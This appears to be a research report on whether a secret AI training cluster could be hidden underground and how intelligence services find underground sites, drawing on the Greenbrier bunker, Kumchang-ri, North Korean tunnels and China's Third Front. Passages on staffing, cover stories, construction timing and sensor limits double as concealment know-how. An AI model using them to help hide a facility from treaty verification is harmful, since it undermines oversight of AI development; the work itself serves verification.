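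The best evidence that a data center could run without technicians is Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed capsule with 864 servers that spent two years on the seabed off Scotland. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people bumping into equipment. But the capsule held no GPUs, and nitrogen doesn't prevent the optical failures that disrupt AI clusters.

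Robots may eventually do some of the repairs. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat parts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). The technology site tbreak reports that the robots are slower than technicians and need people to open doors for them. One worker estimated that a robot able to swap cables could handle up to 80 percent of some workloads. Even then, a site would need electricians, pipe fitters and guards.

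### Staff and supplies

Judging by comparable data centers, the site would probably need a staff of between 100 and 250. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, quotes industry representatives who said a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. At that ratio, the 50,000 square meters of the complete reference site would need about 110. Scaled by power capacity, Lefdal's 47 employees for about 40 megawatts imply about 175 for the reference site, and Andersson's figure of 170 people for a typical 100-megawatt AI site implies 255.

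A secret site would need fewer sales staff but more guards. Keeping one guard post occupied day and night takes about five people. A total staff of 200 seems reasonable, not counting the researchers who design the model, since they could work elsewhere.

A staff of 200 is small by industrial standards. About 140 of them would come to work on a typical day, and three buses could carry them. The staff and their families might number 500. Nobody would notice them in a city, but in an empty valley they would need new housing and probably a school. At an assumed $60,000 each, wages would come to $12 million a year. The project could easily afford that, but the wages would have to come from an employer with a plausible business.

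Building a data center involves far more people than running one. JLARC reports that a single data center building usually takes 12 to 18 months to complete, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Most of them leave afterward with knowledge of the site.

Routine supplies would be inconspicuous. A van could carry a day's spare parts. The cooling loop needs filters and chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, as in any large building. Backup generators make noise and exhaust during their regular test runs, but a covert site may have few generators.

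The site doesn't need a fast data link either. At 4 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 20 trillion tokens of training text take up 80 terabytes, and a finished model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 4 terabytes. A courier could carry either in a suitcase. Without a link, however, the engineers who monitor the run have to work at the site. The operator must therefore either use a cable that others might trace or tap, or station more specialists in an unusual place.

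New hardware arrives less often but is harder to explain. Teague and colleagues put the interval between chip generations at 12 to 18 months. Replacing the whole reference cluster would take about 560 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 70 truckloads at eight racks each. That is far fewer than the 12,000 loads of rock from the computing halls, and nobody would notice a few more trucks at a working mine. The greater danger is that every replacement involves manufacturers, shippers and installers again.

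### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check whether states comply with an AI agreement. Three of them rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. All three have precedents and need no new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. A government that can punish a whistleblower's family would have a good chance of keeping its staff silent.

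An employee who enters the halls can identify the site at once, because racks of accelerators are easy to recognize. Other people know less. A pump supplier knows where the pumps went, a driver knows which tunnel the crates entered, and an engineer's spouse may know only that an AI specialist now works at a mine. Any of these facts could draw an intelligence service's attention to a place it had ignored.

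A halt in publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This clue is weaker for AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. A group of specialists who all left their jobs and moved to the same remote district would be a stronger clue. A state that controls where people live and work, as China did in the 1960s, can isolate such a group more easily.

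### How the risk adds up

If a site has the same chance of exposure every year, the chance that somebody exposes it within a given period is

total chance = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years.

If a secret site has a 20 percent chance of being exposed each year, the chance that it is exposed within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

| Yearly chance | 36 days | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
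|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

The yearly figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often secret data centers are exposed. If 200 people know about a site, a 20 percent chance of exposure per year means each person has about a 1 in 900 chance of exposing it that year.

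The low risk in the 36-day column covers only the training run, and the operator has to build the site first. If the chance of detection is 20 percent a year, two years of construction followed by a 36-day run would carry a 37 percent chance of detection. Using an existing mine that took one year to fit out would lower that to 22 percent. An operator who didn't mind being discovered afterward could finish the run, copy the model and leave.

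The risk of exposure is probably highest during construction, when hundreds of strangers are on site, and lower once the work becomes routine. It rises again with each hardware replacement, and perhaps after a change of government or a round of layoffs. The number of former employees also grows over time, and their reasons for staying silent may weaken.

The years aren't independent either, because some sites are better hidden than others. Suppose half of all secret sites have a 5 percent yearly chance of exposure and the other half 35 percent. The average is still 20 percent, but only 56 percent of the sites would be exposed within five years, instead of 67 percent. Most of the remaining sites would be the better-hidden ones, and their average risk in the sixth year would be about 9 percent. A site that has stayed secret for five years is therefore likely to last longer than the simple formula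 predicts. But a single defector or stolen archive can expose several sites at once.

### The Greenbrier bunker

Between the late 1950s and 1962, the US government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia. The public learned of it only in 1992.

The hotel was adding a new wing, which explained the digging and concrete. The bunker had about 10,500 square meters of floor space, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018), a fifth of the complete reference site's. The museum puts it 720 feet underground. That figure is almost certainly wrong as a depth, since FAS gives 20 feet and congressional leaders acknowledged that the bunker, which relied mainly on secrecy for protection, couldn't survive a direct nuclear hit.

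Paul Fritz Bugas, who ran the bunker from 1970, describes the cover story in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*. Between 12 and 15 government employees worked for a front company, Forsythe Associates, and spent up to a fifth of their time actually looking after the hotel's televisions and audio equipment. They lived in several nearby towns and dressed like the hotel staff. Some of the hotel staff had security clearances and helped with cleaning and mechanical work.

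Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* reports that many neighbors realized within weeks that the new wing was more than a hotel extension. They had seen the enormous hole, the steel doors and the guards. One contractor, who had just installed 110 urinals in a supposed exhibition hall, asked the hotel's manager what it was going to exhibit. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw* reports that builders used earth from the hole to extend the local airport, which could then take the largest jets even though it served a town of only a few thousand people.

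Local people kept quiet mainly because the Greenbrier was by far the area's largest employer, and partly out of patriotism. Most knew about the bunker but had its purpose slightly wrong. They thought it was for the president, so the staff could truthfully deny that rumor.

The secrecy ended after an anonymous tip to a reporter, Ted Gup. The hotel's historian, Robert Conte, understands that it came from someone in the federal government who objected to paying for the bunker after the Cold War. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, a congressional source gave a similar explanation, saying that with the Soviet Union gone, "tongues may be loosening." When Gup asked for a room in the new wing, which guests never did, the hotel checked his background. According to Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*, the hotel's president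 wanted to tell Gup the truth and appeal to his patriotism, but the government wouldn't let him. The Washington Times published first, on May 29, 1992, and Gup's much fuller article appeared in The Washington Post two days later. The government deactivated the bunker in 1995.

The Greenbrier case is good evidence that a yearly exposure risk of 20 percent can be far too high. At that rate, a site would have about 1 chance in 800 of staying secret for the 30 years from 1962 to 1992. One exposure in 30 years suggests a rate nearer 3 percent, but the Greenbrier is famous partly because its secret lasted so long, and counting sites that were exposed sooner would raise the average. It is also unclear whether Soviet intelligence knew about the bunker before the newspapers did.

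An AI cluster would be harder to keep secret than the bunker, which stood ready but mostly idle. Any one of the bunker's three 675-kilowatt generators could run it, so the reference cluster would use more than 200 times as much power. The bunker's permanent staff worked about 400 person-years over three decades. A cluster with 200 employees would reach that total in two years, but a 36-day training run would require only about 20 person-years.

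## How intelligence services find underground sites and work out their purpose

An anonymous tip exposed the Greenbrier bunker. Intelligence services also search for underground sites systematically, using satellites, intercepted communications, ground sensors and informants. They have found thousands, but sometimes spent many years trying to work out what a site was for.

### The Underground Facility Analysis Center

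The main American organization for this work is the Underground Facility Analysis Center, which has operated under the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) since 1997. Martha Duncan, a retired Defense Department official, describes it in The Steady State's *Dismissing Our Intelligence Collection*. The center's original partners had different kinds of evidence. The CIA recruits human sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the Air Force Technical Applications Center listens for nuclear explosions, and the US Geological Survey studies rock. The center's staff includes engineers, geologists, computer modelers and image analysts.

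Any occupied underground site needs air, power, water and cooling, in amounts that depend on what it does, so engineers can help work out its purpose. *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035* (Hart, 2012) explains that the Pentagon's specialists group visible, spectral and thermal signatures together, and put acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic signatures in a second group. Analysts then use engineering models to work backward from the signatures to the equipment that could have produced them.

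*SID and DIA Collaborate Virtually on Russian Targets* (2004), a top-secret NSA newsletter item that later became public, describes how two NSA analysts worked with one from the DIA. The DIA analyst searched Russian newspapers, government decrees and obscure websites for telephone numbers, addresses and names connected with underground sites. The NSA analysts used these leads to improve their interception of communications. A secret data center would leave similar leads, because its owner has to deal with builders, equipment suppliers and a power company.

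Duncan wrote to defend the DIA's analysts against political criticism, and gives no figures for how often the center identifies a site correctly.

### What sensors can pick up

In 1999 the JASON scientists surveyed methods for learning about the inside of an underground site. Happer and colleagues summarized their judgments in a scorecard:

| Method | What it could reveal | Working distance | Usable covertly? | Outlook |
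|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing images over time | Entrances, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Power-line sensors | Current, voltage | About 100 m | Yes | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Chemical effluents, nuclear material | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Up to 1 km with ground sensors, farther with lasers | Yes | Promising |
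| Chemical and biological sensors | Traces of weapons production | On the spot | Maybe | Promising |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Location of machines | About 1 km | Yes | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Yes | Uncertain |
| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | No | Uncertain |
| Gravity gradiometer | Size, shape | About 100 m | Maybe | Uncertain |
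| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | On the spot | Maybe | Not promising |

Chemical and biological sensors would be of little use against a data center because it produces no distinctive substance, but most of the other methods could work.

**Vibration sensing** works because pumps, fans and generators shake the rock they stand on. The standard instrument is the geophone, a small sensor that measures how fast the ground moves. Happer and colleagues estimate that speed as

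speed = 2.5 × (100 ÷ distance) × √power × attenuation,

with the speed in micrometers per second and the distance in meters. The power is the number of watts of vibration that enter the ground, and attenuation is the fraction of the signal that survives losses along the way.

The reference cluster's pumps and fans would use several megawatts. If one watt of that entered fairly good rock as vibration at 100 hertz, a geophone 500 meters away would record ground motion of about 0.2 micrometers per second, roughly 50 times the instrument's own noise in a one-hertz band. At 1 kilometer the signal would be about ten times the noise, but in poorer rock it would be too weak to detect.

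Analysts need at least three geophones to locate a machine, and the geophones work best when they surround it. Knowing that a site has a large fan helps little, since most underground sites have one. The JASON team thought vibration sensing would be most useful during construction, when analysts could follow a tunnel-boring machine and map the tunnels as it dug them.

**Laser vibrometry** measures vibration from a distance. The instrument shines a laser at a surface, and the surface's movement slightly changes the frequency of the reflected light. The best targets are parts of the site that stick out of the ground, such as vents, transformers and exposed water pipes. In trials, the company Litton detected vibrations from a tunnel-boring machine about 50 meters down and from the exhaust stack of underground generators.

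Turbulent air limits this method. The laser's noise was about 30 times a geophone's even in calm conditions, and 300 to 1,000 times a geophone's in daytime turbulence. A laser pointed at bare ground 500 meters from the reference cluster would therefore miss the one-watt signal in daytime. The JASON team considered lasers impractical for sensing ordinary ground vibration from more than a fraction of a kilometer away. Small reflectors on the ground would help, but anyone able to place them could instead place geophones, which are more sensitive.

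**Electromagnetic emissions** come from electrical machinery, whose magnetic field passes easily through rock. The field of a compact source weakens with the cube of the distance. If 1,000 amperes flowed around a loop enclosing 10 square meters inside the site, the field 1 kilometer away would be 1 picotesla (a trillionth of a tesla). Commercial coils can detect fields 10,000 times weaker than that by measuring for about 100 seconds.

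Interference is a bigger problem than sensitivity. Lightning around the world produces magnetic noise at the same frequencies, and so does the site's own power supply. If 1 percent of the current in a power line supplying the reference cluster is unbalanced, the line's magnetic field at 1 kilometer is about 1.3 nanotesla, more than 1,000 times that of the machinery, so a searcher would probably find the line first.

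**Gravity** is slightly weaker above an empty chamber because air has replaced rock. If the cluster's ten chambers lay side by side 100 meters down, gravity at the surface would be weaker by roughly one ten-millionth, or 0.1 milligal. An instrument in an aircraft can measure changes of about 1 milligal, so it would miss the chambers. An instrument standing on the ground can measure 0.01 milligal, but somebody would have to carry it from point to point across the mountain.

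A gravity gradiometer measures how gravity changes over a short distance, and is less sensitive to the movements of an aircraft. Happer and colleagues calculated that it could detect a long tunnel from up to 29 times the tunnel's radius. A hall 20 meters wide and 8 meters high has about the same cross-sectional area as a round tunnel with a radius of 7 meters, which gives a range of about 200 meters. An aircraft flying 100 meters above the ground might therefore detect a hall 100 meters below it. The calculation assumes uniform rock and flat ground, but a mountain's slopes and varied geology also change the reading.

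**Seismic imaging** is how oil companies map rock layers. An explosion or a heavy vibrating machine sends waves into the ground, and sensors record the echoes. The sharpest images show details 20 to 50 meters across in solid rock, so a hall 20 meters wide would be barely visible. Explosions over a foreign bunker would also be hard to keep secret. A passive version uses noise from other sources, such as blasting at a nearby mine, but the JASON team thought it needed considerable research.

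**Electromagnetic induction** detects a cavity because air conducts electricity less well than rock. In tests, a contractor detected a disused mine tunnel 25 meters down in Alaska and the tunnel of an abandoned particle accelerator nearly 60 meters down in Texas, but already knew where both were. Groundwater interferes with the method, and the sensors in the tests had to be placed only 4 meters apart.

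### Why there are "no silver bullets"

The JASON team noted that almost every report on the subject contains the phrase "no silver bullets." As the scorecard shows, no single method is enough. Satellites can search a whole country but mostly detect what is on the surface. Most of the sensors that could reveal what is underground have to be within about a kilometer of the site, so searchers can use them only once they suspect a particular place.

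Even when an intelligence service has found an entrance, it still has a large area to search. *Deeply Buried Facilities* (Sepp, 2000) gives the example of an entrance tunnel 2.4 kilometers long, long enough to absorb the blast from an explosion at its mouth. The facility could lie anywhere within that distance of the entrance, an area of about 19 square kilometers. Covering that area would take 13 geophones if they were placed 1,200 meters apart, or about 120 if they were 400 meters apart. It would take more than a million induction sensors placed 4 meters apart.

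The search for North Korean tunnels under the border with South Korea shows how hard it can be to find underground sites, even with full access to the ground. Hundreds of people searched with aerial photographs, seismic listening and a fleet of drilling rigs, and found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990. Defectors reported that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. The searchers succeeded mostly because of defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and used their instruments mainly to pin down tunnels that defectors had described.

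A data center is easier to find than the record on Korean infiltration tunnels suggests, because a finished tunnel needs little power and the reference cluster uses 150 megawatts. But the JASON team's conclusion about human sources probably applies to both, since an informant can reveal a location that sensors would have missed.

Sensors have improved since 1999. *Counter Underground Facilities*, a 2004 speech by Duckworth, describes work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on networks of acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic ground sensors. By then, background noise limited the best sensors more than their own noise did. DARPA was also about to fly magnetic and acoustic sensors over known underground sites, towing them below an aircraft to keep them away from its vibration. It hoped small drones could eventually find unknown sites and map their layout.

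Duckworth admitted that DARPA still needed to address how to classify facilities. A hospital and a hostile bunker can produce similar sensor readings when both are running on emergency power, and Duckworth expected that telling them apart would require several types of measurement.

Little is public about what happened next. Hart wrote in 2012 that intelligence collection had improved more slowly than the military wanted. The Pentagon later asked its Defense Science Board to study how well the United States could find and attack buried targets, according to Inside Defense. The board finished a secret study of such targets by January 2025 and concluded that more intelligence was needed, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Secret sensors may be much better than the published ones, but the board's conclusion suggests they haven't solved the problem.

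### One data center among 10,000 sites

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough. Suppose exactly one of the roughly 10,000 sites counted in the National Research Council's 2005 study hides a data center, and analysts have a test that recognizes 90 percent of data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other sites. The test would probably flag the data center, but it would also flag about 100 other sites.

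The test would flag about 100 innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is the right one is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100), or about 0.9 percent.

A second test with the same accuracy would clear 99 of the 100 innocent sites, provided that its errors are independent of the first test's. The general rule is

odds after a test = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

The last ratio is 90 here, so each positive result multiplies the odds by 90.

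| Positive tests required | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance of keeping the real data center | Chance that a flagged site is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 100% | 0.01% |
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

Reducing false alarms increases the chance of missing the data center. Requiring three positive results would miss it 27 percent of the time.

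Independent tests are hard to find. Tests for high power use and waste heat would both flag a smelter, because nearly all large electricity users also give off heat. If the second test also flagged half of the first test's false alarms, about 50 innocent sites would remain, and a site flagged by both tests would have only a 1.6 percent chance of being the right one. A record of AI chips going to the site would be a much better second test, because smelters don't buy them.

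The example also makes positive results look more conclusive by assuming that a hidden data center exists. If the chance of that were only 10 percent, a site with two positive results would have about a 7 percent chance of being the data center, instead of 45 percent.

The list may not include the right site. *North Korea's Underground Facilities* (Lewis, 2005) reports that South Korean intelligence officials claimed North Korea alone had built 8,200 underground facilities. That number is hard to reconcile with a count of about 10,000 sites for all potential adversaries, unless the two counts used different definitions. A data center might also be in an ordinary mine, which nobody would have put on a list of military sites. With 100,000 candidates, a single test that wrongly flags 1% of sites would produce 1,000 false alarms.

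Nobody has published error rates for a test of this kind, so the figures of 90 and 1 percent are only illustrations. False alarms have happened in real cases.

### Kumchang-ri

In 1989, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that American suspicion grew when analysts found that the military crew building the site had also built the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The excavated material suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipeline could have been part of its cooling system.

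South Korean reports put the excavation at 400,000 cubic meters and described a large military force around the area, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician, Kim Deog-ryong, claimed the site would start producing plutonium in 2002 or 2003. He thought the elite engineers, the electric wiring and the dam proved that the site was nuclear.

Some people doubted the story. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that members of the American intelligence community had leaked it to influence policy.

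North Korea first said that the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for access. It reached an agreement with the United States in March 1999, and a team of 14 Americans inspected the site from May 20 to 22. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the US government's account. The inspectors measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, which they crossed several times by routes they chose themselves. The tunnels were almost all bare rock, and the inspectors found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from used fuel. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the State Department (2000).

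Kumchang-ri would also have been a convincing false alarm in a search for data centers. Its reported volume was exactly what the complete reference site would need, and it had a substation, dams, a pipeline and guards. But several of these clues were not independent, because any large underground project needs power and water, and in North Korea the army might well build and guard it.

The inspection didn't establish what the tunnels were for. A State Department spokesman said that construction hadn't reached the stage when equipment would normally arrive, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). North Korea could therefore have planned a nuclear use for the site and abandoned the plan. NTI still lists the facility's status as unknown.

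Analysts can also wait for signs of a site's purpose that appear late. In May 2005 the head of South Korean intelligence told lawmakers that a tunnel near Kilju, under observation since the late 1990s, had no known purpose. According to the reasoning Lewis quotes, a nuclear test would require an observatory, extra facilities and many people and supplies, none of which analysts had seen. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test 17 months later, in the same area. The assessment may have been correct at the time, but the case shows that a missing sign doesn't rule out a future use.

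### Yamantau, Isfahan and Beijing

American intelligence services, the best funded in the world, have known for decades about a very large, deeply buried complex at Yamantau Mountain in Russia's southern Urals. In 2004, after years of watching it, they still weren't sure what it was for. An NSA newsletter called its intended purpose a "long-standing issue", and American agencies had set up a working group to resolve it. According to the newsletter, collaboration between NSA and DIA analysts gave the agencies a clearer understanding of which Russian organizations managed the project, but the newsletter doesn't give a purpose. Later secret work may have found the answer.

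Private analysts can now detect new tunnels quickly. In January 2026 Iran began digging north of Isfahan, and by November an observer had pointed out the site on Twitter. *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) follows the work at five tunnel entrances using daily commercial images with 3-meter pixels. The crew had abandoned earlier tunnels on the west side of the mountain, probably because the rock there was unsuitable. The rock dug out on that side was red instead of gray and gold.

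Discovery took about ten months, compared with about four years for Fordow, although many more people now watch Iran. The site's purpose is still a guess. Lair thinks it is a missile base because its entrances resemble those at other missile bases, but is waiting to see whether Iran builds the garages and missile checkout buildings that such bases have. If Iran finishes the site without them, Lair will reconsider.

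The military complex under construction near Beijing raises the same problem. The Financial Times first reported on it in January 2025 and described it as a wartime command center, citing satellite images and American officials. Joe Webster's suggestion that it could hide an AI data center is conjecture.

Guards, deep excavation and a nearby lake are about as likely at a command post as at a data center, so finding them barely changes the odds that a site is one rather than the other. A power supply of 150 megawatts or more, with cooling equipment to match, would make a data center considerably more likely, because a command post needs much less.

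### Signs that point to computing

Analysts can rarely tell a site's purpose from a single sign, but a combination of signs can rule out most alternatives. The table compares the reference cluster with other uses of a large underground space. The entries for those other uses describe typical sites.

| Sign | Data center | Factory or smelter | Command post | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 150 MW, day and night | Sometimes as much | A few megawatts | Very little |
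| Waste heat | Nearly equal to the electricity used | Often large | Small | Negligible |
| Regular freight | Light | Heavy | Light | Occasional, can be heavy |
| Staff | About 200, many of them technicians | Often hundreds or more | Mostly military | Few |
| Distinctive deliveries | Racks, network equipment, liquid-cooling parts | Raw materials | Communications equipment | Goods to be stored |
| Surface equipment | Substation, cooling intake and outlet | Stockpiles, loading yards | Antennas | Loading areas |

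High, steady power use with almost no freight is the most useful combination of signs for identifying a data center. The power use makes a storage depot or a command post unlikely, and the lack of freight makes most factories unlikely. Cryptocurrency mines and some scientific and nuclear sites still fit the pattern. A modern uranium enrichment plant also runs continuously and ships little, but one on Fordow's scale uses far less electricity than the reference cluster.

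To separate a data center from the remaining candidates, analysts would need more specific evidence:

- Electricity use that rises and falls in the regular cycle of a training run, if the operator hasn't smoothed it
- Purchases of accelerators, optical cables or liquid-cooling equipment that lead to the site or its managers
- New shipments of electronics every year or two, without any increase in the site's output
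- AI engineers who move to the area or travel there regularly
- Intercepted messages about failed chips, interrupted runs or replacement servers

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence that a site is a data center. If each sign is five times as likely at a data center as elsewhere, six independent signs multiply the odds by about 15,600. For a site that started with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a data center, that would raise the chance from 0.01 percent to about 61 percent. One intercepted message about a damaged AI server could raise the odds more than all six signs combined, although analysts would have to consider whether somebody had planted it.

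Analysts should also look for signs that a site is not what they suspect. Heavy trucks leaving every day would be evidence against a data center, and so would a substation far too small to power one. At Kumchang-ri, the dimensions of the tunnels ruled out the suspected reactor, but nobody outside North Korea could measure them before the inspection.

Working out a site's purpose can also take longer than the project itself. American intelligence recognized in 1984 that a reactor in plain view at Yongbyon could produce plutonium for weapons. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, writes that as late as March 1989 a CIA analysis still treated civilian power as a possible purpose. The account relies partly on declassified documents, so some officials could have known more from secret evidence. Five years would be enough for dozens of training runs of 10²⁶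 operations on the reference cluster.

### What inspection adds

An inspector who enters a running data center can identify it within minutes. Inspection therefore works best as the last test, after other evidence has shortened the list. In the example above, applying one test would leave inspectors about 101 sites to visit, and adding a second would reduce that to about two.

The difference matters because access can be expensive. After the visit to Kumchang-ri, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million, according to NTI. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States insisted its food aid was purely humanitarian. If the food was in effect the price of access, visiting 100 innocent sites on the same terms would cost $30 billion.

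Advance notice also weakens inspections. Sixty-five days passed between the Kumchang-ri agreement and the inspection team's arrival. The reference cluster's 560 racks would fill about 70 trucks, so an operator with that much warning could remove them by sending out little more than one truckload a day. Removing the pipes, heat exchangers, transformers and heavy cables would take much more work. Inspectors who found a hall with 150 megawatts of power and liquid cooling but no computers would have good reason to be suspicious.

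Nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can test. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, but samples from Yongbyon, which American experts helped to analyze, revealed inconsistencies in that account. AI inspectors would lack this kind of evidence because computing leaves no comparable residue in a room. Once the machines are gone, inspectors can estimate how much computing a hall could have supported, but not what the machines did.

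A visit also covers only the places that inspectors may enter. Froscher describes how American satellite images led the IAEA to two apparent waste sites that North Korea had camouflaged. The agency asked to inspect them, but in March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. The refusal strengthened suspicions that it was hiding plutonium. But North Korea also resisted a visit to Kumchang-ri for months, and the tunnels there were empty.

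## China's Third Front as a precedent for hiding industry in mountains

Between 1964 and about 1980, China built much of its new heavy and military industry in the mountains of its interior, in a campaign called the Third Front that it tried to keep secret. Declassified American reports partly show how well the campaign hid its factories.

### The campaign

In April 1964 the Chinese army's General Staff warned that most of the country's industry was in 14 large coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Meyskens describes in *Mao's Third Front* how Mao Zedong responded by dividing the country into three zones. The First Front covered the coast and the northwest, and the Second lay behind the coast. The Third, in the southwest, would hold a base of heavy industry that the government could retreat to after an invasion.

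China had fought a border war with India in 1962, its alliance with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States had military bases across the region. Mao's colleagues still wanted to concentrate on farming and the coast. Their original five-year plan would have sent 70 percent of investment to coastal areas, according to a source cited in Naughton's *The Third Front*, the first serious study of the campaign. Meyskens argues that they firmly backed Mao only in August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident drew the United States deeper into Vietnam, but Naughton thinks the leadership broadly supported the campaign.

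According to Zhang's *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*, planners required the new nuclear plants to be "near mountains, scattered and concealed", and later to be in caves. Some Third Front projects went underground, but most were ordinary buildings in remote valleys, so the campaign provides more evidence about hiding factories among mountains than inside them.

The government moved nearly 400 state enterprises from coastal cities and mobilized about 15 million workers. The campaign started in the southwest, mainly in Sichuan, Guizhou and Yunnan. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, the government added hundreds of projects in central and northwestern China. Sichuan's share of national investment rose from 7.5 percent in 1963–65 to 13.3 percent in 1966–70, then fell back to 7.9 percent. New construction slowed in 1972 as relations with the United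 States improved, but until the late 1970s about a third of the national construction budget went to finishing existing projects. The Party turned to economic reform in December 1978, and *Third Front Railroads* (2020) dates the end of the campaign to 1980.

### Plant 816

The best-documented underground project is Plant 816, a plutonium factory inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. The main source is *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017). In 1966 the government decided to duplicate its Jiuquan plutonium complex, in the Gobi Desert, and digging began in February 1967. The new site was beside the Wujiang River, where frequent thick fog hid the ground from satellites. The authorities removed the nearby town of Baitao from maps and evacuated its residents, according to IntelliNews' *Project 816*.

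Chongqing Television reported on the plant in 2010. OSC, a US government office that monitors foreign media, summarized the broadcasts in *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010). More than 20,000 soldiers dug around the clock for eight years and removed 1.51 million cubic meters of rock. Their tunnels and passages total 21 kilometers and lie under up to 200 meters of rock. More than 60,000 people worked on the project in all.

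The volume is plausible, even though it comes from broadcasts promoting a tourist attraction. Divided by the floor area Zhang gives, 104,000 square meters, it implies an average height of 14.5 meters, and the main hall is at least 70 meters high. By these figures, Plant 816 has twice the floor area of the complete site for the reference cluster and nearly four times the volume.

The reactor would have produced 600 megawatts of heat and converted up to 100 megawatts of it to electricity, leaving about 500 megawatts of waste heat, more than three times the reference cluster's. Water would have cooled the reactor. A guide in one broadcast pointed out a pump station for highly radioactive circulating water, which suggests the designers planned a closed loop around the reactor. The heat would probably have ended up in the Wujiang. If the river carried 1,000 cubic meters per second, 500 megawatts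 would have warmed it by about 0.12 °C once fully mixed, too little for a satellite to detect. But the builders also put a 150-meter chimney on top of the mountain, and it still stands.

The rock was extremely hard, and progress was slow. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 increased Chinese fears of an attack, and the government decided it couldn't wait for Plant 816. It ordered another plutonium complex, Plant 821, on the surface at Guangyuan in Sichuan. Construction there began in October 1969, and the reactor started up in December 1973.

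The government suspended Plant 816 in June 1982 and canceled it two years later. By then the project had cost 740 million yuan. The builders had finished about 85 percent of the civil engineering and installed more than 60 percent of the equipment, but had never loaded any fuel. Zhang says the government declassified the project in 2002, while the broadcasts say April 2003. The plant opened to Chinese tourists in 2010 and to foreigners in 2016, according to The World of Chinese's *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing’s Mountains*.

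China planned at least two other underground reactor projects in these years and finished neither. At Plant 827, near Yichang in Hubei, workers had built a dedicated railroad, 97 kilometers of paved road and a huge freight depot by about 1973. The plant's two reactors were still being designed when the government ended the project around 1982. Project 820, on the edge of Beijing, was budgeted at 100,000 yuan and cost about 200 million. It left a cave 20 meters wide, 30 meters high and more than 100 meters long, with enough floor space for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The Soviet Union ran three reactors inside a mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26, so a richer state could make the idea work.

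### What American analysts found

American intelligence knew about the policy behind the Third Front. A 1972 study by the DIA, available as FAS's *Discussion*, quotes a Chinese military order from June 1961 requiring new factories and warehouses to be far from cities, "near and into hills". According to the DIA, China began its campaign to disperse and harden military sites in 1959 and extended it to heavy industry in the early 1960s.

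Finding individual sites was harder. China stopped publishing meaningful industrial statistics in 1961, and foreigners could see little of the country. *Chinese Industry from the Air* (Tomlinson, 1967), a secret CIA article, explains how analysts used photographs from U-2 spy planes flown by pilots from Taiwan. Steel mills, oil refineries and aluminum smelters were easy to recognize. Identifying copper refineries and most chemical plants took a trained eye. Titanium plants could be impossible to identify, since two leading American ones occupied old steelworks that looked unchanged from outside.

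New construction was easier to follow because it started with cleared ground, access roads and fences. The CIA was watching four unfinished aluminum plants in 1967. It also concluded from the equipment in a half-built plant near Luzhou, in Sichuan, that the plant would make ammonia and urea, the ingredients of fertilizer. The CIA's *New Rocket Engine Test Facilities* (1971) gives the coordinates of a test site in the mountains of Shaanxi, a Third Front province, to within about 300 meters.

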